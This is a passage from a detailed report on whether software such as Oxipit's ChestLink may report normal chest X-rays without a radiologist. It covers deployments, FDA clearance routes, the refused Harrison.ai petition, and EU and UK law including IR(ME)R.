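The clearest examples are in Lithuania, Oxipit's home country. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* describes its use at the occupational medicine centre of Kaunas city polyclinic, which checks employees, drivers who need a health certificate and people travelling abroad. If ChestLink clears the X-ray, the patient gets the result immediately and can go home. Oxipit says the software can report 26% of all the polyclinic's chest X-rays, which is 40% of the healthy ones. The polyclinic takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, so ChestLink could report nearly 29,000 of them, but the account describes autonomous use only at the occupational medicine centre.

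Šeškinė polyclinic, also in Lithuania, uses ChestLink for the same kind of check. Oxipit says the software reports about 80% of these X-rays by itself and the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. But it also says payment rules still require radiologists to sign off all reports. It seems the doctor acts on the software's result first and a radiologist signs later, perhaps without studying the image. If so, the signature does more to secure the clinic's payment than to protect the patient. The same rules may apply in Kaunas.

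Both sites use ChestLink on mostly healthy people who need an X-ray for a job or a licence. Few of them have a serious disease, so missed disease will be rare among the X-rays that ChestLink clears. The English GP patients in Nash and colleagues' proposal have generally gone to a doctor because something is wrong. A clean record in Kaunas would therefore be only weak evidence that the software is safe for them, and the only records from either clinic are the company's own.

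Other hospitals have stopped short of autonomous use. Leiden began working with Oxipit in 2018 and first tried having the software write complete reports, but this was premature because the software couldn't take in enough of the patient's clinical context. The hospital then turned to separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones and tested ChestLink on about 20,000 images. According to Oxipit's case study, Leiden hasn't moved to autonomous reporting because a physician must validate each result before it goes out. The hospital is exploring whether radiographers or physician assistants could do some of the checking, which would save radiologists' time while still having a person read each X-ray. It is also studying a looser threshold.

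The Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken announced a ChestLink pilot in June 2025. Oxipit (2025) says that the software writes preliminary reports on normal X-rays for radiologists to review, and that the trust hopes to drop the review eventually. A year later, Vestre Viken's *Forskning og innovasjon* (2026), its annual research and innovation report, described imaging AI as a support tool and gave no results from the pilot.

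The trust has reason to move slowly. According to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*, it had spent five years introducing fracture-detection software, and staff were not convinced by the CE mark and the vendor's documents until they had tested the product on their own images. The software did not save radiologists time, though some emergency patients got home sooner.

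Another customer, the German Medical Institute in Limassol, Cyprus, compared three vendors on more than 700 cases and picked Oxipit for detection, triage and pre-filled reports, but chose not to use its autonomous function (AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*).

Oxipit now belongs to a larger company, the Swedish medical imaging firm Sectra, which agreed to buy it in March 2026 and completed the purchase on 15 April (Sectra, 2026). Sectra (2026) says it will keep selling ChestLink in Europe and seek approval in other markets. The announcement does not include the number of hospitals where ChestLink reports without review. In its *Q&A* (2026), Sectra describes the autonomous function as being for "selected cases", under clinical oversight.

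### The tuberculosis precedent

Public health programmes accepted software in place of a human reader earlier, for tuberculosis. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening and triage for people aged 15 and over. Triage here means deciding who needs a further test, not reordering a worklist. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

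Suppose a programme X-rays 1,000 adults, of whom 10 have tuberculosis. WHO's minimum targets for a triage test are a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Software that just meets them would flag nine of the 10 people with the disease and 297 of the 990 without it. All 306 then give a sputum sample to be tested for the bacteria in a laboratory. The other 694, including one person with tuberculosis, go home.

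The sputum test corrects nearly all of the 297 false alarms, so the programme can use a cautious threshold. It does not help the one person the software missed, who is in the same position as the smoker with a wrongly normal report. But staff can estimate how many people the software misses by testing sputum from a sample of those it cleared, without relying on a radiologist's opinion of the image. No laboratory test can confirm that a chest X-ray is normal, because the abnormal findings include cancers, fluid, collapsed lungs, enlarged hearts and misplaced tubes.

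Tuberculosis software also has a smaller task, because it only has to judge whether an X-ray suggests tuberculosis, while a normal report tells a GP that the X-ray shows nothing that needs attention. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few or no radiologists, so the choice is often between software and no reading. In England the alternative is usually a trained reader, though the reading is sometimes late. WHO's recommendation is a good precedent for letting software make a decision without a human reader, but it provides little evidence on whether software can safely rule out everything else.

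### Dividing the cases

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued more generally in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that radiologists and software should take on separate tasks instead of working together on the same ones. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to do this. In the first, software starts, for example by gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist starts and software does the follow-up work, such as drafting the report. In the third, which they call case allocation, software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

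ChestLink is a limited form of case allocation, since it takes only normal X-rays. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar has since proposed that software read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, with the software's output shown to clinicians only when they are unsure. The software's cases could include abnormal X-rays, so this proposal is closer to the kind of autonomy that Gefter opposed.

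Their main evidence is that help from AI often doesn't make radiologists more accurate. Some radiologists accept its mistakes (automation bias), and others give too little weight to its correct answers (automation neglect). "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told RSNA. If that is right, having a radiologist check every X-ray adds less safety than people expect.

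But this doesn't show that software alone is safe enough, which depends on whether its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and on how many of its confident mistakes a radiologist would have caught. In the example of 1,000 GP X-rays, the software clears 322, two of which are abnormal. Reporting these without a radiologist saves 322 readings. It adds one missed abnormality if radiologists would have found one of the two, two if they would have found both, and none if they would have passed both because of the software's "normal" label. One extra miss might be acceptable if it were a minor finding and the time saved led to earlier diagnosis of several cancers, but it would be hard to defend if it were a cancer and the department had no backlog.

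Rajpurkar and Topol accept that complete automation isn't the best arrangement on current evidence, and they want pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. They also suggest a separate body to certify AI for clinical use, since the FDA isn't responsible for how a product fits into a hospital's work. The Radiology Business article *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a company, a2z Radiology AI, so he may have a financial interest in the outcome.

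Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists will find their lists more tiring once software takes the easy X-rays, and that those who rarely see a normal X-ray will become less sure of what one looks like. Trainees also need to see normal X-rays, because recognising one can be harder than spotting a disease. But a member of the radiology team at Šeškinė told Oxipit that healthy X-rays had "no educational value".

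Nash and colleagues suggest returning some normal X-rays to radiologists' lists at random and letting trainees re-read X-rays that the software has cleared. Both would use up part of the time saved. But the same X-rays could serve as the audit sample, so a hospital that already plans to re-read one in ten cleared X-rays would lose little extra time by mixing them unmarked into the ordinary worklist.

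## What US regulators clear and on what evidence

Sectra plans to seek approval for ChestLink outside Europe. In the United States, the FDA would decide, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have authorised any software to report chest X-rays without a clinician. American hospitals can buy many products that mark, score or flag chest X-rays, and the evidence behind each one depends on which of these tasks its maker intends it for.

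### How software reaches the US market

US law divides medical devices into three classes, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device and which can include performance standards and monitoring after sale. Class III devices sustain life, matter greatly to health or may carry an unreasonable risk, and the FDA doesn't know enough about them to rely on general and special controls. They need premarket approval, the strictest review.

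The main types of AI software for reading X-rays are class II devices, and nearly all of these products reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety.

The FDA authorised 1,430 AI devices between September 1995 and December 2025, according to a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of these, 1,376 came through 510(k), and the FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. The consultancy Innolitics counted another 59 between April and June 2026.

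### Four device types

Most software that interprets chest X-rays falls under one of four sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, one each for the diagnosis-scoring, detection, triage and combined products described earlier. The eCFR lists the tests each type must pass.

| Device type | What the clinician gets | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis-scoring software (21 CFR 892.2060) | A rating of a suspicious spot | Clinicians read more accurately with the software; the software's accuracy alone |
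| Detection software (892.2070) | Marks on the image | Clinicians read more accurately with the software; the software's accuracy alone |
| Triage software (892.2080) | An alert about an urgent X-ray | Effective triage, such as a shorter time to review; the software's accuracy alone |
| Combined detection and diagnosis software (892.2090) | Marks and a rating | Clinicians read more accurately with the software; its accuracy alone, including where it places marks |

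All four definitions leave a clinician in charge. The user of scoring software makes the diagnosis, and neither detection software nor the combined type may replace a clinician's review. The triage definition has the most direct limit: "The device does not remove cases from a reading queue." ChestLink is meant to remove cases from the queue, so it could not qualify as triage software however accurate it was.

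Triage software mainly affects when a radiologist reads the X-ray, but marks and scores can change what the radiologist concludes, so the FDA wants evidence of how people read X-rays with them.

Makers usually test whether the software makes clinicians more accurate with a reader study. A group of clinicians reads the same few hundred X-rays with and without the software, often several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Experts decide beforehand what each X-ray shows, and the maker compares the clinicians' accuracy with and without the software. For the combined type, the clinicians in the study must match the intended users in training, certification and experience, so a company selling to emergency doctors can't rely on results from chest radiologists.

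Software can pass such a study and still be unsafe to use without radiologists. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 lung nodules (small round shadows), while the software finds 75, including 12 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. If the radiologists accept those 12 marks and keep their own findings, they find 92. But a hospital that used the software alone would miss 25 nodules, compared with the 20 that radiologists miss on their own.

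### One triage clearance

In August 2023 the FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE, triage software from the Indian company Qure.ai. It looks for pneumothorax and pleural effusion (air and fluid around the lung) on adults' chest X-rays and flags suspected cases on the worklist. The predicate was a triage product for the same two conditions from the Korean company Lunit.

Qure.ai tested the software on old X-rays from American hospitals. Three chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, decided which ones showed the conditions.

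| | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays in the test | 613 | 1,070 |
| X-rays showing the condition | 201 | 344 |
| Sensitivity | 94.5% (190 of 201) | 96.2% (331 of 344) |
| Specificity | 96.4% (397 of 412) | 94.9% (689 of 726) |
| Lunit's sensitivity and specificity | 88.9% and 90.5% | 89.9% and 93.5% |

The formal pass mark was an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95. AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.989 on both conditions. Lunit's figures were reported for its own product, and the two companies may have tested on X-rays of different difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that Qure.ai's software is better.

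The test does address the worry about new hospitals, because the software performed well at American sites that had contributed nothing to its training. Of the training X-rays, 74% came from India and only 3.9% from the United States. Results were similar for men and women and across age groups. Regional coverage was uneven, though. Only 12 of the pneumothorax X-rays are known to come from the South, and Qure.ai didn't know the region of another 145.

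The evidence on speed is weaker. Qure.ai reports that its software takes an average of ten seconds to analyse an X-ray and put the flag on the worklist, against 14.66 seconds for the Lunit product. Ten seconds is negligible if the X-ray would otherwise wait for hours, but the measurement doesn't show that a radiologist opens the X-ray any earlier. The federal code lists a shorter time to review as one way to show that triage works, but the FDA accepted accuracy plus a prompt flag instead. Whether patients wait less depends on how the hospital uses the flags.

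The software's flags would also be wrong more often on an ordinary worklist than these figures may suggest, because a third of the X-rays in the pneumothorax test showed one. If only 10 in 1,000 did at a real hospital, the software would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 36 of the other 990, so roughly four in five flags would be false. This is tolerable for triage because a radiologist reads every X-ray and can see when a flagged lung is intact.

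Qure.ai disclaims any use of its software without a radiologist. Doctors may not rely on its results alone for clinical decisions, and the company does not intend it to rule out either condition or replace a clinical assessment. The absence of a flag is therefore not a negative result, and it gives no information about other diseases. The software looks only for air and fluid, so it would not flag the 64-year-old smoker's cancer even if the cancer were plainly visible on his X-ray.

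### Recent products and their limits

Newer products cover more findings. In September 2026 the FDA cleared Chest XRay, software from DeepHealth that marks suspected findings on the image, including lung nodules, pneumothorax and abnormalities in the centre of the chest (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). It is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model, a general model trained on a very large dataset and then adapted to particular tasks (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

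A maker can also apply for breakthrough designation, which gives it closer contact with the FDA during review but no permission to sell. Hall's *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software* (2026) reports that Aidoc received one for triage software that looks for lung collapse and for air in the centre of the chest. Imaging Technology News reports that designations also went to report-drafting tools from Aidoc in June 2026 (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and from Harrison.ai in November 2026 (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

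The FDA clears specific claims about specific findings, so companies expand their US products in small steps. Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries, holds nine clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company contrasts this with systems that check for more than 100 findings at once, and says radiologists in Sydney or London can use far more comprehensive tools than those in Chicago. In October 2025 it asked the FDA to change the rules.

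### The petition to skip 510(k) review

Harrison.ai proposed letting a company with an earlier clearance sell further products of the four types without a new 510(k). To sell a triage product, the company would need an earlier triage clearance. For the other three types, an earlier clearance in any of the three would be enough, so a company with cleared software for marking lung nodules could also sell software that rates suspected cancers.

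The FDA would no longer check the evidence before a product went on sale, but companies would still have to meet all the existing special controls, including the accuracy tests and reader studies. They would also have to monitor their products after sale, let hospitals export the results, put the instructions for use inside the software, and sell only to sites that trained their staff. The main users would have to be people who could interpret the images without the software.

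The law allows such exemptions for class II devices. The FDA considers whether the type of device has a history of false claims or inherent risks, whether its makers understand what makes it work safely, and whether a changed product would still belong in the same class. It also considers whether users would readily detect harmful changes, by looking or by routine testing, before anyone was hurt. A petition succeeds automatically if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days, a period that would have ended around 20 April 2026.

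The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. The RSNA (2026) objected that radiology AI can miss findings or set wrong priorities without anyone noticing, whereas an ordinary device would visibly break down. It also argued that the FDA can learn little about a company's lung nodule model from its mammogram (breast X-ray) model. But it agreed with Harrison.ai that the current rules suit AI poorly, because makers often have to freeze a model after clearance while hospitals' patients and machines keep changing.

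The American College of Radiology (2026) neither supported nor opposed the petition outright. Its members worried that companies might obtain an easy clearance just so they could market harder products, and that too many new devices would arrive at once for the FDA to catch the bad ones. Small practices would have to trust the manufacturers, because these practices rarely have the staff to test software and get no dedicated payment for doing so.

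If the FDA granted the exemption, the ACR wanted limits on it. Experience with one kind of device or scan wouldn't count for a very different one, and a clearance for a narrow model generally wouldn't cover a foundation model. Makers would have to publish a summary of each product, because exempt products would no longer have 510(k) summaries like the one for qXR-PTX-PE. Their customers would have to join a national registry such as Assess-AI. The ACR also wanted a new way to report faults, since radiologists who disagree with software seldom stop work to notify the FDA and instead write their own view in the report.

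One of the ACR's suggestions would have reduced the evidence the FDA requires. The ACR wrote that if every user can interpret images independently, reader studies may matter less and the FDA could rely on the software's accuracy alone. Harrison.ai wants this too, because reader studies are slow and expensive. But experts are also prone to automation bias and automation neglect, and testing the software alone can't reveal either.

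### Why the FDA refused

On 1 April 2026 the FDA denied the petition in a 16-page letter. Carey reports that the agency gave three main reasons. It said an earlier clearance doesn't show that a company is good at developing such software, let alone every later product. It said marking a finding and rating one are different tasks, and each needs its own tests. It also said the petition would have let manufacturers judge the risk of their own devices and choose the remedy, without giving the FDA a way to evaluate their plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

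Over several years, FDA reviewers put every 510(k) application under one of the product codes for this kind of software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the testing or its results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance, so the FDA took this as evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes that review catches. Harrison.ai replied that if every applicant fails at first, the standard itself should be reconsidered. The hold rate is consistent with both readings, because it doesn't show how many of the problems would have harmed a patient and how many were disputes about study design. Harrison.ai also points out, fairly, that the FDA doesn't track how often companies drop findings from a product to get it through review.

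The petition also claimed that radiologists readily detect harmful changes in the software, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this claim. A radiologist may not know whether the software was right about a particular patient until it has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. For a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a biopsy may be the only way to tell a true alarm from a false one.

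For chest X-rays, the FDA's argument is stronger for some software faults than for others. A radiologist can usually dismiss a box drawn around an ordinary rib. A missed nodule is harder to notice, because the radiologist has to find it unaided to know that the software missed it. A gradual decline in performance is harder still to notice. Suppose a hospital has ten pneumothoraces a month and the software's sensitivity for them falls from 95% to 85%. The software then misses one more a month. If ten radiologists share the work, each sees about one extra miss a year, which none of them could distinguish from chance.

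The FDA refused to assume that clinicians' vigilance could replace testing before sale, though Brady and colleagues' point that clinicians typically notice a failure before the report is final can still hold for a single patient. The FDA's reasoning makes things harder for autonomous AI, because nobody compares its normal reports with the images except in an audit.

The FDA pointed Harrison.ai to an existing option, the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, a company describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA agrees to the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. Harrison.ai says this doesn't solve its problem, which is the amount of evidence needed for a product with many findings.

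### The route for an autonomous reader

A company that wanted to sell an autonomous chest X-ray reporter in the United States would have no predicate (an already marketed device to compare it with). Triage software wouldn't qualify, even if it used the same model, because it is intended to reorder a worklist that a radiologist reads in full. The company could instead make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new device type in class I or II with its own controls. If the FDA thought controls couldn't manage the risk, the product would stay in class III and need premarket approval.

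Calling an X-ray reporting product "decision support" wouldn't exempt it from FDA oversight. The American College of Radiology notes that the FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 keeps software under its oversight if it analyses medical images to produce diagnostic recommendations.

The FDA has used a De Novo for autonomous diagnosis before, when it authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) in April 2018 to check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

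Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's account of the IDx-DR trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training, so the trial tested the software in roughly the conditions where clinics would use it. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's results.

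Of the 819 patients with a usable result, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4% against a target of 85%. Its specificity was 89.5%, above the 82.5% target. That works out to about 581 negative results, of which 25, or one in 23, were wrong.

This miss rate is much higher than in the chest X-ray studies that Nash and colleagues cite, where software kept sensitivity above 99%. The FDA could accept it partly because the patients had no symptoms, the software looked for one disease, and those with a negative result should come back in a year. The FDA also required warnings that the device doesn't look for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. The man with the six-week cough has symptoms and no second X-ray booked, and his GP would take a normal report to cover everything a chest X-ray can show.

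The reference standard would also be harder to set for chest X-rays. The eye trial had an established grading scale and better images than the software had. A chest X-ray trial could use CT scans, but these would expose healthy people to extra radiation and reveal many small findings that no X-ray could show. A panel of radiologists would be easier to use, though they would first have to agree on what counts as normal.

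It would also have to be larger. If software missed two of 198 abnormal X-rays, its measured sensitivity would be 99%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as about 96%. In the earlier example of 1,000 GP X-rays, software with 96% sensitivity would miss eight of the 200 abnormal ones, compared with two at 99%. Reliably distinguishing 96% from 99% would take many more abnormal X-rays than the eye trial had patients with retinopathy.

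No company appears to have FDA clearance for software that reports chest X-rays without a clinician. None of the software types listed in sections 892.2055 to 892.2100 of the federal code covers such reporting, and the rule for software that helps staff take images requires a warning that only qualified professionals may interpret them. The code can lag behind the FDA's decisions, so a clearance could exist that it doesn't yet reflect. But the trade press covered DeepHealth's ordinary clearance within two days of the announcement, and would very likely have reported the first clearance of an autonomous chest X-ray reader.

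If a company does succeed, its competitors will have an easier time. The De Novo for IDx-DR created a device type that later products could use as a predicate, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. Four years later, the FDA (2022) cleared one of them, AEYE-DS, through an ordinary 510(k). The controls the FDA wrote for the first chest X-ray reporter, including how many misses it would allow and in which patients, would therefore also apply to the products that followed.

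## What European and UK law allows

No company appears to have permission to sell autonomous chest X-ray reporting in the United States. Oxipit has had permission in Europe for ChestLink since 2022, in what the company counts as 32 markets, but several of the hospitals described earlier still have a doctor check the software's results. This is partly because different laws cover the product and the hospital. EU device law requires the manufacturer to show that the product is safe enough to sell for a stated purpose. Other laws, many of them national, determine who may interpret an X-ray and when a computer may make a decision about a patient. A hospital that buys ChestLink legally can therefore still break the law by using it as Oxipit intends.

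### What the CE mark covers

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into risk classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong result could do. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Almost all medical software is Class IIa or higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

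ChestLink is in Class IIb. The wording of Rule 11 could support Class III, since a patient whose cancer goes unreported may die of it, but the same reasoning would apply to detection software that fails to mark the cancer. The class therefore doesn't show whether a product works without a radiologist. ChestLink's certificate describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting", which would also fit software whose output a radiologist reviews, so a hospital has to read the intended use to find out.

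Makers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance. From Class IIa upwards, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The company chooses and pays one of dozens of these bodies. The notified body audits how the company develops and monitors its products and reviews the technical evidence. For Class IIb, it may review the file of one representative product from each group instead of every product. After the sale, the company must collect data from use and update its safety report at least once a year.

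The company's evidence has to cover clinical benefit, which the MDR defines to include outcomes related to diagnosis. A maker can therefore meet the requirement by showing that its software sorts X-rays accurately, without a trial showing that patients start treatment sooner or live longer. The MDR requires a public summary of the evidence only for Class III and implantable devices, so a European hospital considering ChestLink depends on what Oxipit chooses to publish or share. American hospitals, by contrast, can look up how qXR-PTX-PE performed on 613 X-rays. A CE mark means that a notified body accepted the company's case for the stated purpose. It doesn't establish how the software will perform on a particular hospital's machines, so Oxipit starts by running it on the hospital's old X-rays.

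The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the MDR, including Rule 11. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to avoid placing software in too high a class when it has little effect on patients. The revision is unlikely to help a company whose software determines whether anyone looks at an X-ray.

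### Who may interpret an X-ray

EU countries must also follow a 2013 directive on radiation protection, Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom. Under it, a doctor, dentist or other entitled health professional takes clinical responsibility for each medical exposure to radiation, and this responsibility includes evaluating the result. Each country decides which professionals qualify.

It is less clear whether the professional has to look at every image. A country could accept that a radiologist who sets the software's threshold, audits its work and answers for its errors is responsible for the results, much as a laboratory director is responsible for blood counts that a machine produces. Another country could require a person to interpret each X-ray. Payment rules and professional guidelines add further limits. Lithuanian rules, for example, still require a radiologist's signature at Šeškinė polyclinic.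 Oxipit in effect faces a separate set of national rules in each of its 32 markets.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, this category includes any AI-based device that a notified body must assess, so ChestLink is high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

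These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The Commission had wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, but Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully covered, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The pending MDR revision could reopen the question of whether they stay fully covered.

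Article 14 probably won't require a radiologist to read every X-ray. The amount of oversight it requires depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical devices. However, under Article 14, the overseer should also be able to override the output in any particular situation, and a radiologist can't override a normal report on an X-ray they never see. Nash and colleagues propose letting the referring doctor ask for a radiologist's review, which would partly address this.

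### Decisions made only by a computer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Nash and colleagues count a clinical diagnosis as such a decision and describe Article 22 as a right to opt out. They want hospitals to label AI-generated reports and let patients choose a human reader.

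An opt-out may not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in the credit-scoring case *SCHUFA*, that Article 22 is a general prohibition with exceptions. For health data, the only exceptions are the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Unless its country had passed such a law, a hospital would need the 64-year-old smoker's explicit consent before letting software report his X-ray alone. If he refused, the hospital would have to send the image to the ordinary worklist.

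The *SCHUFA* judgment weakens one defence a hospital might raise, that the software only issues a report and the GP makes the decision. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, and a GP who cannot see the image relies heavily on the report. The defence is stronger in an emergency department, where the treating doctor also looks at the X-ray.

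The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that are looser overall but still strictly limit automated decisions that use health data. The EU was still negotiating its own changes to the GDPR when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared in summer 2026.

### Why UK hospitals can't use it alone

Hospitals in England, Wales and Scotland take X-rays under *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* (IR(ME)R), and Northern Ireland has similar regulations. The Society of Radiographers points out that the regulations are criminal law. The most important duty here falls on the "employer", in practice the NHS trust or private hospital, so the employer, not Oxipit, would be in breach if that duty were not met.

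Nash and colleagues conclude that IR(ME)R currently prohibits autonomous reporting because a human operator must be the final signatory. The prohibition comes from reading several provisions together, as no sentence in the regulations mentions a final signatory or bans software from reporting alone.

Under regulation 12(9) of IR(ME)R, the employer must take steps to ensure that a clinical evaluation of each exposure is recorded. IR(ME)R defines clinical evaluation as "interpretation of the information resulting from an exposure, including the outcome and implications". (In the MDR, the same term means the manufacturer's assessment of evidence about its device.) Clinical evaluation is one of the "practical aspects" of an exposure, which are the work of operators, people whom the employer has entitled to do that work and who need adequate training. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure)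 (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) added software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation" to the definition of equipment. The operator therefore carries out the evaluation, using the software as equipment.

Oxipit or the hospital would find it difficult to claim to be the operator, because the training requirements cover subjects such as anatomy and the fundamentals of clinical evaluation, which a company can't study. They might still try, because Regulation 12(9) doesn't state who must carry out the evaluation, and a "person" in English law can be a company.

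Official guidance is more restrictive. In its *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, the UK health department states that such software "may be used to support clinical evaluation but cannot be used autonomously". The guidance isn't binding, and only a court could settle the point, but inspectors may refer to it when deciding whether to act. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, written for software developers, states that only qualified and trained people can be responsible for clinical evaluation.

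In August 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), guidance that the college wrote with radiography and medical physics bodies, took the same position and added, "Exposures that are not clinically evaluated are not justified." On this view, a hospital that let ChestLink clear the smoker's X-ray would have exposed him to radiation without justification, even if the software was right. Any hospital can therefore safely follow Nash and colleagues' conclusion, although they state it more simply than the regulations do.

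IR(ME)R also covers X-rays for jobs, visas and insurance, so a British clinic could not copy the health checks in Kaunas, even though its patients would be at much lower risk than the smoker.

However, the regulations don't require the operator to be a radiologist. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of an intensive care doctor who checks the position of a tube on a bedside chest X-ray and records the result in the patient's notes. In another example, nurse practitioners and doctors in an emergency department use fracture software while they evaluate X-rays themselves. A hospital could probably use ChestLink's normal reports in the same way, with no radiologist involved, if a trained and entitled emergency doctor examined the whole image and recorded a reading. The software would then be assistive. For a GP's patient, the GP would need access to the image, training in chest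 X-rays and formal entitlement.

Having a radiologist sign a batch of the software's normal reports without opening the images would not solve the problem. The college says that a signature means accepting responsibility for the task, and that a person who delegates a task remains legally responsible for it. The British Institute of Radiology's *Clinical Evaluation* (2025) also treats AI as an aid that should not replace human judgement.

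British hospitals can run autonomous software in a silent trial because a person still reports every X-ray. Under IR(ME)R, they must keep an inventory of the software that assists evaluation, including its version. They must also test the software before use and at regular intervals, define acceptable performance, and act if the software falls short. Autonomous software would need the same checks, so some of the legal framework for supervising it already exists.

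### Proposals to change the UK rules

Ministers can change IR(ME)R without an Act of Parliament. They signed the 2024 amendments on 2 September, laid them before Parliament the next day and brought them into force on 1 October. A similar instrument could let hospitals entitle software to evaluate X-rays it classes as normal with high confidence, provided a named person was responsible for its evaluations. Deciding how many missed abnormalities to allow would be harder than drafting the instrument. Nash and colleagues want radiologists, radiographers, regulators, companies and patients to agree on safety thresholds first.

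The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on AI in healthcare. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported a year later. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it recommended staged authorisation, in which a new product would start under close supervision with tight limits and gain fuller authorisation based on its results in use. The commission also called for continuous monitoring, public information about the safety of each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

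Those powers would include fines, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission also recommends that contracts set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls, so that frontline staff don't carry them all.

HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports the commission's proposal that oversight of autonomous AI should "mirror" the assessment of healthcare professionals. Systems would have to show their ability over time before taking on more complex work.

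The comparison with professionals is hard to apply because errors are rare. If software had to complete the 400 supervised X-rays required of a new reporting radiographer, it would clear about 129 as normal at the rates in the earlier GP example, and on average miss fewer than one abnormality. A product three times as dangerous might pass the same test. But unlike a radiographer, software can be tested on tens of thousands of old X-rays before it is used.

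The recommendations are advisory, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate cross-government response. Even if ministers accept them all, a staged authorisation from the MHRA would cover only the product. Hospitals would still need someone to evaluate each X-ray until ministers amended IR(ME)R, which the Care Quality Commission, the health and care inspectorate, enforces in England. The National Commission's work with the public also found that people expect meaningful human oversight, which leaves open whether regular audits would count.

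### Breast screening as a test case

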